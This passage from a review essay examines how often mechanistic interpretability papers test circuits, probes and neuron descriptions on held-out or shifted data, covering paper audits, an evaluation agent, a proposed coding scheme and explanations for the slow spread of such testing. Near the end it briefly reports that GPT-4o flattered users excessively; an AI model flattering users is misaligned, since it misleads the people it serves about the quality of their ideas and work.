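Lin and Liu examined falsifiability more directly. They chose ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probes and causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model. One person coded each paper. On falsifiability, a paper scored "yes" if it included a falsifiability test, "partial" if it only analysed how sensitive its results were, and "no" if it did neither. None scored "yes", three scored "partial" and seven scored "no". Two of the three "partial" papers mainly showed how existing methods fail.

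Lin and Liu's scores are a poor measure of testing on new data because they mainly concern the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. Two papers scored "no" even though they had tested explanations on new inputs. Wang and colleagues tested a prediction on adversarial prompts, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested descriptions of neurons on text about the concepts the descriptions named.

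They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who worked independently. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. On falsifiability they agreed on 77% of the papers. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.52 for falsifiability, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 52% of the papers by chance. It was only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder later recoded the 30 papers on that question, agreement with the original codes was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08).

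Abstracts alone would be even less suitable for counting held-out tests, because authors usually identify their prompts in the methods section or an appendix. An abstract may report a circuit's faithfulness without indicating whether the prompts used to score the circuit were also used to find it.

Lin and Liu state that they chose the ten papers deliberately and that their sample cannot estimate how common a practice is.

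### Rerunning studies on new models and data

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, came closest to testing findings on new data across a sample of studies. They built MechEvalAgent, the AI agent that Chenhao Tan discussed in his 2025 talk. It reads a study's report, code and data, reruns the experiments, and fills in a checklist of items that each pass or fail. Three items concern generalization:

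- **New model:** the finding makes a correct prediction about another model.
- **New data:** the finding makes a correct prediction about a new example.
- **New task:** if the study proposes a method, the method also works on a similar task.

Each item requires only one successful example, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or example. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every run, but this is still lenient. Suppose a finding holds on half of all new examples and each attempt tests one of them. With three attempts per run, the finding would pass a single run 87.5% of the time and all three runs about two-thirds of the time.

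The sample contained 30 studies. People wrote ten, and AI agents produced the other 20, half of them replications of known results and half investigations of open-ended questions. All the failures on generalization occurred in the human-written studies. Bai and colleagues explain that human researchers often write demonstration code for one architecture, while the agents' tasks were not tied to one. A study can therefore fail because its code is hard to move to another model, even if its explanation would hold there, so the failures do not show that the agents' findings were more general.

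More than 90% of the studies failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusions. These pooled figures can reflect the agents' work more than published research. For example, 80% of the 30 studies failed the item on error bars or statistical tests, including all 20 by agents but only four of the ten by people.

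Three of the researchers evaluated the same studies by hand with the same checklist, one person per study. They took 2.2 hours per study on average, and 3.35 hours for a human-written study. Their judgments matched the agent's more than 80% of the time overall, but less often on generalization. For the replications, the researchers and the agent agreed on only 30% of the verdicts about whether a method works on a new task, because they differed over what counts as a new method. When testing a finding on a new model, the agent sometimes checked only whether the early layers played a similar role, which the researchers considered insufficient.

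MechEvalAgent measures whether a finding holds up in a test that someone else runs later, not whether the original authors ran such a test. A paper whose authors never tried a new prompt can pass if its finding happens to hold on one, while a paper that openly reports a failure on new prompts might not pass.

### What can be said about prevalence

Only one of these figures sets an upper limit on how common held-out tests are. Suh and colleagues report that Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the 300 papers they reviewed relied only on anecdotal evidence, which presumably means showing a few examples. Those papers cannot have scored their explanations on held-out data, so at most about two thirds of the sample did. The true share could be far lower, because a quantitative test can use the same data used to find the explanation. The review covered explanation methods in general and appeared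 in 2023, so it may not describe current work on circuits or SAEs.

For mechanistic interpretability, the best available evidence is the judgment of researchers in the field. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues wrote that researchers typically find and analyse circuits using a narrowly defined prompt format. In 2025, Sun wrote that most current work relies on interpretations tailored to a fixed task and model, and cited seven studies as examples. These judgments agree, but each was written to introduce a paper meant to address the problem it describes, and neither is based on a count of published studies.

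Both also concern shifted data more than held-out data. A researcher can use one narrow prompt format and still set some prompts aside for scoring, as in the circuit workflow that Rai and colleagues described as common in 2026. So held-out tests may have become routine in circuit research even though shifted tests remained unusual.

The evidence shows most clearly that testing on new data is established but not universal. In the wider field of explainable AI, a substantial minority of papers in one large sample had no scored test of any kind. In mechanistic interpretability, some researchers have tested on held-out or shifted data, while others, including those behind some of the best-known results, scored their main explanation on the same kind of data they used to build it. The audits do not show whether the share of papers with a held-out test is closer to 20% or 60%, or whether that share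 has risen.

### A count that would settle the question

A direct count is feasible because the field is still small. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 19% of their papers, roughly 120 from six conferences, as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Two people could read all of them, which would leave no sampling error for those conferences. But their four search words are too narrow, because an abstract may mention only a "circuit" or a "probe". A better list would include such terms, and a person would then check that each paper makes a claim about what some part of a trained network does.

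Much of the field's work also appears outside the main conferences. Lin and Liu included workshop papers and Anthropic's online series on transformer circuits. An auditor could draw a random sample from each of these sources and report the results separately. For a large source, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with a sample of 100 papers and about 18 with a sample of 30.

For each paper, the coders would judge only the main explanation in the abstract and record the most demanding test the authors ran on it. If other claims counted, a paper could be recorded as tested on shifted data just because its authors tried one component on unusual inputs.

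| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery data only | The authors scored the explanation on the examples they used to build it | A neuron's label, judged on the sentences that suggested it |
| Separate, but used for a choice | The authors also used the test examples to choose a setting | A circuit whose size the authors chose on the test prompts |
| Held-out | Same source, and the authors used the examples for nothing else | A description of a neuron, scored on other excerpts |
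| Shifted | The examples differ in a stated way, which the coder records | A circuit for sums of two numbers, tested on sums of three |
| Unclear | The paper does not say whether the two sets overlap | New prompts from one set of templates, with no mention of a split |

A paper can have both a held-out test and a shifted test, so the coders would record each separately. They would also record tests on other models, such as Trott's, in a separate column.

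The "unclear" code separates poor reporting from poor testing. Lan and colleagues combine the two by instructing the language model in their auditing tool to mark an item as false when the evidence for it is missing or unclear. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, which grades 13 well-known claims, uses "Not tested" for criteria that the published work did not evaluate and "Weak" for inadequate or contradictory evidence.

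The coders should also note how broad each claim is, so that they don't penalize authors who limited their claims to the kind of data they tested. The more useful figure would be the share of papers that claim more than their test data can support.

For shifted tests, coders would need to record whether the new data could expose a wrong explanation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. It also cites Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), who found that common faithfulness metrics can mislead on text from a new domain. The coders would therefore note whether the authors compared their explanation's score with a random explanation's score on the same data.

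Two people would code each paper independently from the full text and appendices, after practising on papers outside the sample. They would fix the rules in advance and publish a kappa for each code, along with the passage that supports each decision. Bai and colleagues needed 3.35 hours to rerun and evaluate a human-written study. At that rate, two coders would need about 800 hours in total for 120 papers. Reading the papers without rerunning their code should take much less time.

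Once people have coded some papers by hand, a language model could extend the count to thousands of papers. Researchers would need to check the model's labels against the human ones on this question, using enough papers with and without held-out tests to estimate how often the model labels a paper as having a test it lacks and how often it misses a real one. They could then correct the estimated share of papers with held-out tests for both errors.

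## Why the practice spread slowly

Nobody appears to have surveyed interpretability researchers about why they did not test their explanations on new data. Researchers have proposed several reasons, mostly for the field's wider lack of validation. Each reason implies that certain tests should be missing, so we can compare it with published work.

| Proposed reason | What it predicts | Support |
|---|---|---|
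| Cost | Laborious tests are missing, and cheap ones are common | Good for natural text, poor for new templates |
| No ground truth and no shared benchmark | Researchers skip tests that nobody outside the project requires | Good for the benchmark, poor for the ground truth |
| The dataset defines the task | Shifted tests are missing, held-out tests are common, and claims are narrow | Mixed |
| Close study of single cases | Papers report many experiments on few kinds of input | Plausible |
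| Publication outside peer review | Peer-reviewed papers test on new data more often | Weak |
| Rewards for novelty | Surprising failures appear in print, and routine checks do not | Plausible, but only together with the missing benchmark |

### Cost

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have struggled to validate their hypotheses because of "high costs in terms of time and cognitive labor". This explains the absence of some tests on new data better than the absence of others.

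Scoring a finished circuit on fresh prompts from a template takes little work. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, used 500 prompts to find a circuit for the greater-than task and 500 to evaluate it. A second template adds little work. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 task variants with 800 prompts each, or 25,600 in total.

Searching for a new circuit on each template used to take more computation. Early automated methods intervened on a model's connections one at a time. A later method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all of them with three passes through the network (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). Repeated searches became more common after this change, as would be expected if computation had been the main obstacle, but other conditions changed in the same years.

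Testing on natural text takes much more work. To test the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) on novels, a researcher would have to find sentences that name two people and repeat one of the names, where the next word should be the other name. Each sentence would need a counterpart for the ablation. Someone would also have to mark the positions the circuit depends on, such as the second mention of the subject, whereas a program can locate them automatically in a template. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that circuit methods have only recently begun to handle inputs of varying length.

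Working out what each component does takes the most labour, because researchers have to design a new experiment for each guess, as Sharkey and colleagues note. Few researchers would repeat all this for a second kind of text. Even Nainani and colleagues, who rescored the IOI circuit on new prompts, left part of the changed mechanism unexplained.

The effort involved is therefore a good explanation for why researchers skipped tests on natural text and tests of the detailed account of a circuit. It hardly explains why they would skip a second template, or why held-out testing became routine for probes, whose labelled datasets can also take substantial effort to build.

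### No ground truth and no shared benchmark

Casper's criticism of the field started from the problem that researchers had no known answer to check explanations against. In the early years, each paper also used somewhat different techniques, and researchers had not agreed on what evidence would show that they understood a circuit. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers still did not widely agree on good standards in 2026.

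Researchers applied standard neuroscience methods, such as disabling parts and recording responses, to the 6502, an early microprocessor whose workings are fully known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. Anyone who applied the same methods to a brain would have no diagram to check the results against.

However, researchers can test an explanation on new data without knowing the correct one. Faithfulness is measured by comparing a circuit with the full model, which anyone can run on a new prompt. Bills and colleagues compared their descriptions of neurons with the neurons' real activations on other text. Ground truth would help show that an explanation is correct, but researchers do not need it to find that an explanation fails on new examples.

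A better explanation is that interpretability has no shared benchmark. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a public test set, so a method that works only on its own training data scores badly. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks this pressure and has no clear signals of success. If a researcher scores a circuit only on the prompts used to find it, no outside test shows whether it fails on other prompts.

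This explanation predicts that held-out testing will spread once a shared benchmark exists. The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition fits that prediction, because its organizers scored every entry on private data. Benchmarks probably helped make the practice routine, but they did not start it. Bills and colleagues had used separate excerpts in 2023, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* appeared in February 2025, three months before the competition's call.

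Interpretability benchmarks also have a weakness that ordinary ones lack. Researchers do not know which algorithm a network has learned when they train it in the usual way. They can force it to learn a known algorithm, but it may then no longer resemble the networks that people want to understand. A method can therefore do well on the benchmark and still produce wrong explanations elsewhere.

Newer software may reduce the effort of testing circuits and make it clearer which tests to run. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, compares circuits found on different random samples of the same task and rescores a circuit on variants of its prompts. It also tests a circuit on a related dataset without searching for a new circuit. For IOI, the related dataset places the names in two-sentence contexts, and for a circuit found on questions about hazardous cybersecurity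 knowledge, it contains questions about biology. If effort and the lack of standards were the main obstacles, such tests should become common in papers as researchers adopt these tools.

### When the dataset defines the task

Circuit researchers usually define a task by its data. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines it by inputs, expected outputs and a measure of performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the same convention, in which a distribution of prompts specifies the task, and a circuit implements the task if it performs nearly as well as the full model on prompts from that distribution. Researchers can therefore reply to a critic that testing a circuit on new prompts addresses a new question. For example, a circuit's failure on a sixteenth template does not refute a claim about the 15 templates on which it was found.

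Recent evidence supports this justification. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in three models. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, and attention heads received different signals in each. In GPT-2 the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended heavily on smaller changes in wording. On a four-language version of the task, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components often differed.

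Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates formed two groups, with circuits sharing many connections within a group and almost none across groups. If a model handles two templates differently, researchers should not expect one circuit to cover both, and each circuit may correctly explain its own template.

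Overlap between circuits, however, is only a rough guide to whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs of task variants whose circuits transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs whose circuits transferred neither way. Two circuits can therefore differ in many connections and still work on each other's prompts, although an overlap near zero is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms.

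Even where this defence holds, it does not justify skipping a held-out test. The 15 IOI templates can produce far more prompts than any researcher uses to find a circuit, so researchers can test the circuit on a fresh sample without changing the question they are studying. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from one larger set and searched for a circuit on each. EAP-IG, a widely used search method, found noticeably different circuits, even though the prompts were of the same kind. Their new method was more consistent in many cases and about as consistent in the rest.

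*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that a circuit faithful on a whole distribution is also faithful on any part of it. This is true if the circuit has to match the model on every prompt, but when faithfulness is an average, a circuit can score well overall and poorly on part of the distribution, as Miller and colleagues' uneven scores for IOI show.

The defence also holds only if authors limit their conclusions to the dataset, and they often do not. Wang and colleagues' subtitle describes a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and does not mention templates. Rai and colleagues describe a common workflow in which researchers build a dataset meant to represent a task, find one circuit, and interpret it as the mechanism for the task. That conclusion also covers prompts outside the dataset, because the dataset is meant to represent the whole task.

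Whether a new template poses a new question for the model has to be tested. Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues could show that models treat templates differently only because they compared several. An author who uses this defence without such a comparison is guessing that it applies.

The limit also matters for controlling models. Wu and colleagues tried to use a circuit found on one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

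Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as all the prompts that engage the same circuit. This would replace human categories with the model's own, but it would make the defence circular. Whenever a circuit failed on a prompt, researchers could say that the prompt belonged to another task, so no result could count against the circuit. The definition would allow a test only if researchers predicted in advance which prompts belong together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to make such predictions.

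Probably few researchers skipped tests because they deliberately held the narrow definition, since they would then have made narrow claims and used held-out prompts. Wu and colleagues list six earlier works that assumed the opposite, that a model uses a single circuit for each task. Under that assumption, testing a second template seems redundant because it should lead to the same circuit. The narrow definition also gives researchers a reason to skip that test. The list is fair evidence that researchers assumed a single circuit, but it is an inference that this assumption led them to omit tests.

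### Close study of single cases

Some researchers approach interpretability as a natural science. Sharkey and colleagues compare it to biology, where researchers study a few species, such as fruit flies, in depth and apply what they learn to others. A researcher working this way might run dozens of experiments on one behaviour in one network before looking at a second. The IOI study fits this description, since Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in many ways but mostly on one set of templates.

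Exploratory work also makes it harder to keep validation data separate from the data used to form hypotheses. Each experiment can suggest the next hypothesis, so prompts used to test one idea help form another. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers rarely describe this process and present only the final account, so readers can't tell which prompts influenced it. Researchers who use templates can solve this by generating new prompts, but those who use natural text have to set examples aside before they know what the experiments will require.

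Neuroscientists themselves warn against using the same data to select and to test, so the comparison with natural science does not justify leaving out the test. Concentrating on one case has also made some later tests easier. IOI in GPT-2 Small became a standard example, so Miller, Nainani, Franco, Rai and their colleagues could all re-examine it with different methods or prompts. Sharkey and colleagues want the field to agree on a few such standard networks so that researchers can check new results against old ones.

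They also warn that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. Researchers who study a task with one obvious template may not think to ask about others. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared how often researchers with different views of the field test on new data.

### Publication on blogs and forums

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the separation between two groups that study language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing what networks learn since about 2016, and had already argued about baselines for probes and mistaking correlation for causation. Mechanistic interpretability began with image classifiers and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its researchers came from outside natural language processing, or from outside machine learning, often because they worried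 about the risks of advanced AI.

Until mid-2023, this second, newer group shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed publication, arguing that it could speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Popular guides for newcomers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that, as a result, the newer group repeated old debates and reinvented existing methods.

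One possible explanation is that blog posts did not go through peer reviewers, who would have asked for tests on held-out data. The record gives this little support. Wang and colleagues' paper passed peer review at ICLR in 2023, although they had found and scored the circuit on the same templates. Some of the more demanding work appeared outside peer review, including causal scrubbing, Casper's criticisms, and the Google DeepMind team's comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes on shifted data.

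The second, more plausible explanation is that newcomers did not know what earlier researchers had learned about testing probes. If so, testing should have improved as the two groups began to mix after 2023. Circuit researchers did move towards testing on separate sets of prompts in those years, but faster search methods and shared benchmarks arrived at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much the mixing contributed.

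### Rewards for novelty

Lan and colleagues observe that researchers under deadlines gain much less prestige from checking existing results than from publishing something new. Orgad and colleagues add that conferences can accept a paper for a novel method even if it doesn't show that the method is useful. Both are informed descriptions by people who work in the field, not measurements.

Other fields also reward novelty. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) reports that software engineering venues favour new techniques over replications and negative results, and quotes a researcher who thinks that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new'". Machine learning rewards novelty too, yet its researchers routinely test classifiers on held-out data. The reward for novelty alone therefore cannot explain why interpretability has been slower to adopt the practice.

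The desire to publish something new, combined with the lack of a benchmark, can explain why the practice spread slowly. Researchers who propose a new classifier usually have to show that it beats older ones on a test set, so wanting to publish leads them to run a held-out test. A new circuit can be presented as a discovery without any such score. Researchers who want to publish one therefore have no incentive to run the test, and some reason to avoid it, since a poor result might spoil the paper.

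A preference for clear stories could also have slowed the spread of held-out validation. An account of IOI in three steps is easier to present than one with exceptions for several sentence types. But this is hard to check, because papers that were abandoned or rejected over untidy results are mostly not public. ICLR did accept at least one paper with an untidy result, in which Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed their hardest test of completeness.

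Novelty also helps some tests on new data get published, because a paper that overturns a well-known explanation is a discovery. If novelty is rewarded, the literature should contain some striking failures and few routine checks. The published work roughly fits this pattern, although nobody has counted how many papers of each kind there are.

### What a young field needed

Lan and colleagues think a new field benefits from a free-form start, because nobody yet knows which experimental practices are good. They do not regard the lack of standards in interpretability as a failure, and they think researchers have only now gained enough experience to agree on some good practices. Orgad and colleagues also defend exploratory work, and credit the IOI study with helping lay the foundations for later research on circuits.

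Researchers who did not test on shifted data have a strong defence. To choose an informative shift, they needed some idea of how circuits vary, which they could get only by studying several. Skipping held-out data is harder to defend, because anyone with a template can generate fresh prompts without knowing anything about circuits.

Standards have also risen without formal rules. One AI safety researcher known for scepticism had dismissed much of the early work as unproven stories, but reported a definite improvement. Colleagues dated it to the 2020 research on circuits in image classifiers. Casper criticized that research for not correcting for the number of hypotheses the researchers could have tested. Both assessments can be right, because the research could be much more careful than earlier work and still lack an important check.

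Sceptics of interpretability have mostly pressed for things other than held-out or out-of-distribution validation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers six objections: that interpretability is impossible, that analysis is overrated, that interpretability is only analysis, that it has not improved models, that scaling up models will make it obsolete, and that it has not made AI safer. He replies to the first that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems.

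Potts concedes most to the last argument. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wants the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way", with deeper theory, studies of phenomena people care about, and more concrete improvements to models.

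None of the six objections is that explanations fail on new data, and the critics who wrote between 2016 and 2023 did not ask for held-out tests of explanations either. A researcher who wanted to win over these sceptics had more reason to build a useful tool than to try a second template. The texts are good evidence that demand for such tests was weak. Stronger demand would plausibly have changed what researchers did, though the texts don't establish this. Weak demand, unlike limited resources, could help explain the slow spread of tests that needed few resources as well as those that needed many.

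Some researchers may also see no need to further test the explanation behind a useful tool, such as a steering vector that changes a model's behaviour as intended. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define and measure good steering. If a tool passes one benchmark but fails on cases that come up in use, they recommend retesting it on data closer to those cases.
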